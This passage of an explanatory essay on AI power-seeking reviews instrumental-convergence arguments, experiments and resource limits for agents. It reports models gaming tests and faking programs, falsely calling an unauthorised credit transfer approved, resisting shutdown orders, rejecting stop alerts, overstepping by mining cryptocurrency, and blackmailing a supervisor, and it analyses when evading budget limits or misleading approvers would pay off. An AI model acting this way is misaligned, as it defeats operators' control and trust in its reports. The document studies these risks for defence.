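Next he proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might, for example, count sheep. In the example with the buttons, suppose nine harmless end states replace shutdown behind the left button. Nine of the twelve end states are now behind that button, so the best one is there in three quarters of the rankings, which reverses the earlier result.

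If the counting is reliable, operators have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. If it seems silly to expect a capable agent to fall for this, because it would value all nine ways of counting sheep about equally, then the number of end states does not predict what agents will do. Thorstad is sympathetic to this second response, but he points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument.

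He makes a related point about shuffled values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap those two numbers on paper, but that does not mean he was lucky to avoid having the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffled versions that favour crime, but it does not make him any more likely to be a criminal.

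These objections are decisive against one use of the theorem, which is to treat "three quarters" as a forecast.

A defender of the counting argument can reply that end states matter to the extent that they differ in ways an agent might care about. Futures in which an agent keeps running with money and machines differ in the speed of websites, the number of paperclips and the fate of whales, while nine ways of counting sheep hardly differ at all. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on which goals agents are likely to have, and the counting argument was appealing because it could be made without knowing that.

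### Carlsmith's narrower claim

Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is less vulnerable to these objections because it does not assume that goals are drawn at random. He writes about agents that are already misbehaving in pursuit of problematic objectives, and claims that they will generally have incentives, other things equal, to gain and keep power. As Thorstad sets out the argument, it also requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways, so it could succeed even if nine in ten agents did not.

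Thorstad answers that it matters how misaligned those systems would be. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not something to fear. He doubts that training will produce systems that care very little about human disempowerment, partly because language models understand morality rather well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible reasons.

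A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. Some of the Hugging Face agents recognised that their attack was unethical and joined it anyway, so understanding that an action is wrong does not guarantee that a model will refrain from it. But a break-in is far less serious than a takeover, and the incident does not establish that a model would pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe.

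Carlsmith's claim also leaves room for restraint, because it holds only "other things equal." Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

### When nobody can say which option gives more power

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices this makes more likely. He finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its desires.) He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. More resources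 can give an agent more choices later, but they do not always do so. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea against both critics. He measures the power of a position by the range of "lotteries" it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If a new position offers every lottery the old one did and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the new position. If the added lotteries let the agent do better whatever its goals are, it is almost certain to choose the new position.

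Tarsney thinks that money, energy and compute come close to extending an agent's range of achievable outcomes in every direction, although he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". Survival usually does this too, because a living agent can do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

Gallow had already called such results uninteresting, since anything without a downside, such as a birthday candle, is harmless to have. Tarsney's best answer is that an agent will accept some risk to reach a position that is better for every goal. An agent might take a small risk to get compute, but it would not risk anything for candles if it had no interest in them.

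Most real choices involve trade-offs, and here Tarsney's conclusions favour the critics. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of influence. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Which is better depends on the agent:

| Agent | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
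|---|---|---|
| Dreads one outcome (value 0) and likes the rest (value 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants one outcome (value 1) and dislikes the rest (value 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. An operator therefore needs more than instrumental convergence to decide whether to withhold a veto or a larger budget.

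The difficulty disappears near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would get a value of 1 from absolute power, and almost as much from nearly absolute power. Convergence therefore predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining such power. It predicts much less in a world where many strong parties hold each other in check and seeking power is dangerous.

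Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, but he says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's finding of no bias towards resources is little reassurance if the chance is that high.

### What denial has to overcome

On a weak reading of instrumental convergence, extra resources would help with most goals, so agents will tend to take them when doing so has little downside and doesn't conflict with their other values. The critics accept most of this. It means that simply not rewarding acquisition won't prevent it, but resource limits can still be manageable. They have to make taking extra resources a net loss for the agent, as a discovery rate above 5% did for the server agent's second account. Any good values the agent has gained from training will also help restrain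 it. Experiments are needed to find out whether current language models take resources in such situations.

On the strong reading, many agents would pursue resources even if doing so seriously harmed people. A limit would have to withstand every method the agent could find to get around it, including persuading the manager to lift it, and the operator could not rely on the agent's scruples. The theorems do not establish this reading, but Thorstad and Gallow have not refuted it either, since they mostly argue that nobody has made the case for it. An operator with thousands of agents has to worry even if only a few of them would behave this way.

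On either reading, Tarsney's result suggests that limits can be useful. An agent with $40,000 a month and no way to get more is far from absolute power, and agents that far from it will often want different things if their goals differ. The limits have to be in place before an agent gets close, because an agent that already has a good chance of near-absolute power has the most to gain from breaking them.

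## What present systems do when extra resources would help

Researchers can test current models by giving an agent ordinary work, leaving extra resources or access within its reach, and counting how often it takes them. The rates are mostly low, but they rise sharply when the agent can't finish its task with what it has, a situation that matters a good deal for denial.

### Ordinary administration work

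In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of an isolated Linux computer. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks, such as configuring a service or creating a user account, in a single conversation and saw its test results as it went. Each model did ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

In this study, power-seeking meant acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. For example, a model that has to give an auditor read-only access to some logs might also give itself permanent administrator rights. A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. People then checked those 51 and rejected 11. The table shows the corrected rates beside the average scores the judge gave for gaming the tests, a form of reward hacking.

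| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Gaming the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 2.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.5% |

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed the tests more often than it sought power. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server and then deleted the test script. GPT-5 mini could not compile a database program, so it wrote a fake one that returned the answers needed to pass the tests.

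Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5.56% probably overstates its tendency to seek power. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started the next one unprompted, guessing what it involved. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination. Grok 4 Fast's clean record can also be explained by its giving up on hard tasks after four or five turns and never completing more than 43% of them.

The four conditions differed in what the model was told about consequences. In one, it was told that it would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and in another, that people would review its work for shortcuts. A third condition included both messages, and the baseline included neither. The rate of power-seeking was 1.00% with the termination threat alone and 2.00% at baseline, a difference of seven tasks in 700 that could easily be chance. With both messages, the rate was 2.14%.

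The threat had clearer effects on particular models. Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair earlier failures more often and gave its pass rate as the reason. GPT-5.2 gamed the tests more. With both messages, it completed 75% of its tasks, up from 57% at baseline, but it also gamed the tests most in that condition, so the manager of a real system could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

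Azarm and colleagues also report a result that bears more directly on human control, though they excluded it from their power-seeking figures. In some runs, they sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its work, with a verification code mentioned in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Opus reasoned that an attacker must have stolen the code, because the alert arrived as a user message rather than a system message. The researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation. Such suspicion helps against real impostors, but a genuine order to stop may not take effect if it depends on the agent believing it.

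The low power-seeking rates depend heavily on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the seven models tested. It flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, so it can recognise blatant cases. But people checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks it passed as harmless, found no errors, and assumed the rest were harmless too. If the judge was wrong about even 1% of the 2,749, the number of real cases would rise from 40 to about 67.

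Task difficulty seems to have mattered more than the threat. Models sought power 8.7% of the time on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% on tasks that took five turns or fewer. Gemini's hallucinations may account for part of this gap.

### A shortage and a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested shortages directly. Each of its seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. One task closely resembles the server agent's situation. A team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent has to keep the provider from slowing the service down. The official procedure is to scale the service back and ask for more money. The shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent can submit a job under somebody else's privileged account or disable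 the controls that would shut down an expensive training run.

The researchers ran ten models three times on each task under eight conditions, for 1,680 attempts. Programs checked the final state of the computer, for example whether credits had moved, so the main results did not rest on a language model's opinion. The models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. The reported differences between conditions imply the following counts:

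| Condition | Shortcuts, out of 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Rule vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The headline figure of 5.1% combines different kinds of cases. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules allowed the shortcut, so the models weren't disobeying. When the rules clearly forbade it and the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 attempts, or 2%. When the official procedure was blocked, the rate was 17.6%.

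Comparing the two permitted conditions gives the best evidence here that models take resources because those resources are useful. Both conditions gave the same permission, but the count fell from 17 to 1 when the shortcut no longer helped with the task. Dramatic language about the stakes had almost no effect.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts towards the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure before breaking the rules, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before acting. When scaling back still left the team 500 credits short, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 from another team and noted that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortage and left the task unfinished. Some final reports were also false. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved".

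The rate of shortcuts depends heavily on which model the operator chooses. Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts in 17.3% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 attempts each. The other eight models together averaged 2.2%.

An operator who refuses to raise an agent's budget may put it in something like the blocked condition. The agent still has a task that it can't finish with its own resources, and other people's resources may be within reach. This suggests that denying resources can cause some of the behaviour it is meant to prevent. The experiment does not show that this is inevitable, because the blocked condition always left the agent with a tool for taking the shortcut. An operator who refuses an agent more money can also prevent it from moving another team's money.

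There may be easier remedies too. When the researchers repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The samples are tiny, but the second remedy seems especially sensible because it gives the agent an alternative to failing the task or breaking the policy.

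### Orders to shut down

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported the best-known experiments on whether models resist shutdown. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did so between 88% and 95% of the time.

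Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a less alarming explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The user had asked the model to finish the maths problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them, without making clear which mattered more. They ran a similar test 1,000 times in each of several versions on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

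| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown ordered after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% cannot be compared with Palisade's figures because this test counted even a brief attempt to save work as non-compliance. The clear instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 attempts.

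A model that valued its survival for its own sake would have a reason to resist shutdown even after finishing its task. These models resisted only while a shutdown would have interrupted the work, so they probably treated staying on as an instrumental goal. This would not reassure someone who worries about instrumental goals, and a commenter on the post made roughly that objection. The commenter argued that the models still see that avoiding shutdown is useful but currently care more about explicit instructions, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful thing that might prove useful. One of the researchers replied that the models may have reasoned only about their immediate task, and that the results are not evidence of a general tendency to preserve themselves.

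Both sides accept that a clear instruction stopped the resistance in these tests. But if a manager tells the server agent to keep the website up at all costs and forgets to mention shutdown, the agent may still work around a shutdown order. The researchers regard this as a real risk of accidents and do not claim that their wording would work everywhere.

Thorstad gives other reasons for caution about the original result: resisting shutdown did no significant harm in the experiment, the result came from one study of one task, and most of the resistance that persisted under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

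### Whether reinforcement learning makes it worse

If reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue whatever helps them succeed, it might also make them more likely to seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers released saved versions from many points in its training. They gave 16 of these versions the same 76 written scenarios, on topics such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and running copies of itself. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

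The share of such answers was 25.0% after the model was trained on example answers and 38.2% after further training on preferences between answers. The next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded results that a program could check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. The share reached 46.1% early in this stage, at step 200, and ended at 11.8%. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end of training.

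Reinforcement learning did not increase this behaviour overall, at least in these models. Much of the early rise came before reinforcement learning started. The peak may be partly noise, since each scenario accounts for 1.3 percentage points and the neighbouring copies scored 34.2% and 38.2%. The evidence for the later fall is stronger.

It is less clear what the fall means. The models described what they would do but had no tools to do it. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model may have become less likely to express such reasoning without becoming less likely to use it. They also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If later training made the model think longer, some answers may have been cut off before they reached a plan, lowering the score. A second automated judge agreed with the first only 69% of the time on average and 55% of the time at the peak, which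 is not much better than a coin toss.

The kind of reward probably matters. A program that checks maths answers gives a model little reason to acquire anything, while an agent that learns by running code on real servers has many more opportunities to do so.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow (2025)*, by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of a coding agent called ROME. When a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, the developers first treated it as an ordinary security incident. But the alerts kept returning, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The developers found in the logs that the agent itself had diverted training processors to mining cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

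None of this was part of a task or needed to complete one. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the episode to warnings about convergent instrumental goals, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) called it a side hustle.

The evidence about motive is much weaker. The developers describe the events as "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning, but their account includes no transcripts, no count of how often the events happened, and no experiment to distinguish between possible motives. Mining would have been an instrumental strategy if the agent had planned to use the money for something, but the developers do not describe any such plan or identify who would have received the coins. Mining also used computing power without helping with the assigned task. The agent might have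 been reproducing what it had learned about how people use powerful servers, but that is also speculation.

The incident gives good reason to think that an agent can turn one resource into another without being asked, in this case compute into something close to money. The developers' first sign of it came from the firewall rather than the training results. They responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the agent's training.

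### How far to trust these tests

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects produced anecdotes such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in AI research: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories, and words like "pretending" that assume a human kind of intention. They say they want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

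In one of their examples, someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another dessert is better. Nobody would worry about human extinction if the model wavered between the two, yet a model that wavers between finishing its maths problems and shutting down is doing formally the same thing. This supports Google DeepMind's reading of the shutdown experiments, but only up to a point, because an operator has much more reason to care about wavering over a shutdown than over a dessert.

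The criticism about contrived scenarios applies most strongly to a well-known experiment in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. Summerfield and colleagues note that the scenario left the model no other way to meet its goal. Some of the OLMo scenarios are also leading. One prompt tells the model to describe steps that "humans may not immediately notice", which is practically a request for the behaviour. By contrast, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept the shortcut out of the prompt and varied one condition at a time, so their results are harder to dismiss as contrived. The ROME incident was not contrived, but it is an anecdote without a control.

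Models that recognise a test pose a more awkward problem, because this could make them behave either better or worse than usual. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of its non-compliant attempts. When the instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance, there were fewer non-compliant attempts, but the share rose to 89%. A model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle may resist more than it would in real use. In the shortcut experiment, a Gemini model's reasoning included the claim that breaking the policy would make it "fail an alignment test", which is a reason to behave better than usual. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 records, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

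### What low rates mean for many agents

If an agent misbehaves on a task with probability *p*, and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the rate is 1% per task and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one incident in 100 tasks is about 63%. A company with 1,000 agents that each do ten tasks a day would run 10,000 tasks a day. At GPT-5 mini's rate of 0.28%, the lowest nonzero rate in the system-administration tests, it would have about 28 incidents a day.

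If a behavior never occurs in *n* independent attempts, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1.8% for 168 attempts. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 attempts in one experiment but had a corrected power-seeking rate of 1.03% in the other.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks before deployment by measuring how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so developers can extrapolate from a small test. The behaviours included power-seeking actions, and the forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test.

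Most of the incidents in these experiments would be small. A finance department can reverse a transfer of 500 credits, and a rate of minor rule-breaking shouldn't be treated as a probability of catastrophe. The assumption that agents fail independently is more worrying, because agents that run on the same model or communicate can all go wrong together, as about 700 did in the attack on Hugging Face.

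Denial could produce the same kind of cluster. If the company cut the budgets of all 1,000 agents on the same morning, so that none could finish its work, all would face something like the blocked condition. At that condition's average rate of 17.6%, about 176 of them would take a shortcut that day if they had the means. The number might be zero with GPT-5.5 and would probably be higher than 176 with one of the Gemini models.

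## Limiting compute, money and access

An agent that runs short of resources can take a shortcut only if one is available, so the design of the limit matters a lot. Operators mostly use spending caps, compute quotas, time limits and restrictions on access.

### Caps, quotas and time limits

In late 2025, an engineering team left four AI agents working together on research. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification in a loop for eleven days before the team received a bill for $47,000. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses the story to show what can happen when a system has no budget limit, no stop condition and no live record of its spending. Nothing in the story suggests that the agents wanted money. Most spending limits exist to prevent this kind of waste, and controlling a misaligned agent would be a second use for them.

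The company that runs the server agent could combine several limits:

- The spending cap stays at $40,000 a month.
- A quota allows at most 50 machines at once. At $1 an hour each, 50 machines cost $36,000 over a 30-day month. Without the quota, the agent could respect the monthly cap and still rent 40,000 machines for an hour.
- Each machine shuts down after 24 hours unless the agent renews it, and the agent's own password expires every week unless the manager renews it.

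Ye and Tan put limits like these into a "contract" that ends as soon as the agent uses up any one of them. Their example allows 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), 50 calls to other software, ten rounds of work and $5. Such an abrupt end is harsh for a website, which would go down the day the money ran out. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that usage limits also waste money, because an agent that hits one may leave its work unfinished. A softer limit at $35,000, where the agent has to start releasing spare machines, would make it less likely to reach the hard limit.

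Writing the budget into the agent's instructions is not enough. Ye and Tan cite earlier work which found that language models often exceed a budget in their prompt when the budget is tight. A program outside the model has to refuse the spending, and Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, describes one that works roughly as follows:

1. It estimates the most that the agent's next request could cost.
2. If that is more than the agent has left, it refuses the request.
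3. Otherwise it sets the estimated amount aside and sends the request.
4. It then subtracts the real cost and returns the rest to the budget.

Many existing tools check the budget only after the agent has committed the money. Checking beforehand reserves more money than needed, since Khan's default estimate sets aside four to six times what the requests turn out to cost. Checking beforehand is also unreliable for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the program cannot bound in advance.

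Khan collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports about 21 software projects. These cases show that the problem recurs, but not how common it is. Some overruns happen when an agent hands work to helpers that share its budget. Two helpers may check a balance of $100 at the same time, each see enough for an $80 job, and spend $160 between them. In Khan's test of this situation, a program without safeguards overspent in all 30 runs, while one with a properly locked counter never did.

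The software in *Concordat* (2026) takes each helper's allowance out of its parent's, so the same dollar can't be spent twice. A spending limit is itself software, so it can have bugs. In an early version, splitting an allowance this way could increase the parent's allowance, and the developers fixed this in the next version.

### Giving access only where the task needs it

Operators rely on the principle of least privilege, rather than a spending cap, to guard against harmful actions that cost almost nothing, such as deleting a database. *SkillScope* (2026) quotes the classic definition by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, that a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

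*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels. For the server agent, they might look like this:

| Level | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can rent and release machines but has no tool for opening accounts |
| Use of a tool | It can release machines only when traffic has fallen |
| Details of a request | It can rent only approved types of machine |
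| Data | It sees how many people visit the site, but not their names |
| Delegation | A helper that reads the logs cannot rent anything |

Most operators are far from limiting an agent's access to what each task needs. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's finding that identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Operators shouldn't leave this choice to the agent, even though it may just be picking the first tool that works rather than seeking power.

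Companies have usually granted permissions by job role because nobody had time to reissue an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this constraint no longer applies, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can immediately work out which permissions it needs. An agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued, so the paper argues that the protection should hold as agents become more capable.

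That is true of the missing credential, but a person or a system still has to judge what access the task needs. The agent can't finish the task if it gets too little, and some of the protection is lost if it gets too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

Governments broadly favour the principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists guidance from Singapore, the United States and China that supports it, but adds that the principle is "not yet an enforceable regulation". Developers cannot impose it everywhere either, because people who run open-source agents on their own computers decide what those agents can access. Huawei Cloud warns these users against granting permissions with a single click to save time.

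### Tao's proposal to limit resources by law

Yong Tao, a decision analyst, wants the law to require some of these limits. *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) defines a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources. On this view, people who keep the power to authorise resources also keep control of what an AI decides.

Three of Tao's six mandates follow from this. Developers would have to build in a step where the user authorises the resources for an AI's actions. AI systems could not own resources, a rule that raises legal questions. They also could not vote or hold an office that let them direct an organisation's resources. The server agent could spend the company's money with the manager's authorisation, but it could not become its finance director.

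The user can give authorisation in advance. In Tao's example, a passenger who orders a driverless taxi authorises the electricity for the whole journey. Tao would require explicit approval for decisions that could do serious harm, but would let market forces set the threshold, subject to recognition by a regulator. This seems a weak point, because the customers in that market buy the system to avoid having to approve everything.

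The proposal rests on Tao's premise that even a superintelligent AI is software on chips that people supply with power, and that it can act physically only through controls somebody has connected to a computer. If people keep the most important switches off the network, an AI has to get a person or robot to operate them. Tao infers that these safeguards can work regardless of how intelligent the AI is.

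The premise is true of present systems, which all run on hardware that somebody owns. But it does not guarantee that the right person will switch them off in time. ROME's developers owned the processors that their agent diverted to mining cryptocurrency, and they still needed a firewall alert to learn that something was wrong.

The person who wants to stop an AI may also not be the one who can cut its power. The manager of the server agent can close the company's account, but the cloud provider controls the building, where other customers' websites also run. Tao concedes that a model running in the cloud may be difficult to switch off.

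Keeping switches off the network makes sense for weapons or a power station, but it's less useful for the server agent, whose job is to control machines through software. If an employee had to walk over and turn on each machine, the company would have little reason to use the agent.

Tao also acknowledges that an AI might persuade one of its many users to help it, or might command robots. Tao proposes severe penalties for people who help and the same built-in controls for robots, and calls the remaining risk residual human error. That may understate the risk, because if the hardware argument succeeds, persuading people becomes one of the main routes left to a misaligned AI. Although the paper's title refers to complete control, its abstract claims only control "as completely as humanly possible".

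### How scarcity changes the incentive

A limit also changes how much an agent would gain by getting around it. Suppose the server agent has *r* units of compute, and its chance of keeping the website fast this month is

r/(r + 1)

With one unit the chance is 1/2, and with nine it is 9/10. One more unit raises the chance by

(r + 1)/(r + 2) − r/(r + 1) = 1/[(r + 1)(r + 2)]

An extra unit has a value of 1/6, or about 0.167, to an agent with one unit and 1/110, or about 0.009, to an agent with nine. The tighter limit makes an extra unit about 18 times more valuable.

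It also makes the agent willing to take larger risks. Suppose the agent cares only about this month's website and can take one unit against orders, but will fail if the manager catches it. Taking the unit is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below 1/(r + 1)².

| Units the agent has | Chance of success | Gain from one more unit | Taking a unit pays if the risk of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
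| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 6.25% |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.009 | 1% |

A manager who catches one unauthorised purchase in ten would deter the agent with nine units but not the agent with one. An operator who cuts a budget may therefore need to spend some of the savings on supervision.

Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) uses shadow prices to ration an agent's tokens. The shadow price is zero if the agent has tokens to spare and positive if the budget limits it. As it rises, the framework pushes the agent towards shorter reasoning, which is what an operator would want. But a high shadow price is equally a reason to look for more tokens, and which of the two the agent can do depends only on the rest of the system's design.

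Scarcity doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the agent has to move a large database, and the job needs ten machines at once. An agent with one machine gains nothing from a second, so it has no reason to break a rule to get one, and it stays within its limit.

The same agent would gain a great deal from nine extra machines. If it cared only about this job, it would have nothing to lose by trying to get them, since it is otherwise certain to fail. An agent with nine machines has a similar incentive to get just one more. So if an operator wants to put a dangerous task out of reach, a cap slightly below the requirement is probably the worst choice. A cap far below it is safer, if the operator knows what the task requires and the agent can't find a way to do it with fewer machines.

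*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) called for research into when acquiring resources is an optimal strategy. In these examples, the answer depends on how the chance of success rises with resources and on the risk of getting caught. Real tasks may combine both patterns, with no chance of success below some minimum level of resources and diminishing returns above it.

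### Ability and motive

Cutting the agent from nine units to one lowers its chance of success from 90% to 50%, but also strengthens its motive to get more. The stronger motive matters only if the agent has a way to get more, in which case it may lead the agent to undo the cut.

Denying an agent things its task doesn't require avoids much of this problem. The server agent is just as likely to keep the website fast without the payroll passwords, so withholding them gives it no new reason to look for them. Withholding machines during a traffic surge does give it a reason to seek more, because it needs them to do its job. The shortcut experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues fit this distinction, since models almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help with the task.

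This gives operators a reason to be strict about access and fairly generous with the resources a task uses. But a misaligned agent with goals beyond its task may want the payroll passwords anyway. And although an agent given $100,000 a month has little reason to seek more for the website, it can do more damage with that money than with a smaller budget.

### Where limits fail

A spending cap doesn't limit what the agent could get from other people, and the manager may not find out about it, because the company's records show only the company's spending. Preventing this requires some control over whom the agent can deal with, which is hard when its job involves dealing with outsiders.

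People can also lift limits. In *Concordat*, the model can request a step that needs approval, but only an approver outside the model can grant it. An agent could still get approval by giving a convincing but misleading reason, and the approver often depends on the agent for information, as the manager does for traffic forecasts.

Sometimes the approver is another agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. If the agent can influence other agents, its reach also depends on what they can do. A review that checks each permission separately can therefore miss a dangerous combination.

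Small allowances can add up in the same way. If the database job needs ten machines, ten agents with one machine each have enough between them. A thousand agents with $40 each have $40,000. An operator can cap the total as well as each agent's share, and can restrict transfers between agents. But this cap on the total covers only the operator's own agents, and no single operator can see what agents at several companies hold together.

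## Laws that stop AI systems from owning property

A law against AI systems owning property would limit what an agent can keep, rather than what it can spend. It would apply to every operator in a state, whereas a spending cap binds only the operator that sets it. The law would also apply to an agent that had escaped its operator's control.

### What legal personhood provides

In law, a person is anything that can have rights and duties of its own. Human beings are natural persons. Companies are juristic persons, which the law treats as persons for practical reasons. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) trace the idea of juristic persons to Pope Innocent IV, who is traditionally credited with explaining, in a commentary of 1250, how a monastery could have rights without having a soul.

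A legal person can own property, make contracts that courts will enforce, and sue in its own name. If the server agent were a legal person, it could buy the machines it now rents for the company, hold the cloud provider to a contract, and sue the manager for taking the machines away.

The law can grant some of these powers without the others. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical purposes and can split up. A legislature could, for example, let people sue an AI without letting the AI own anything, but the AI would then have no assets to pay damages.

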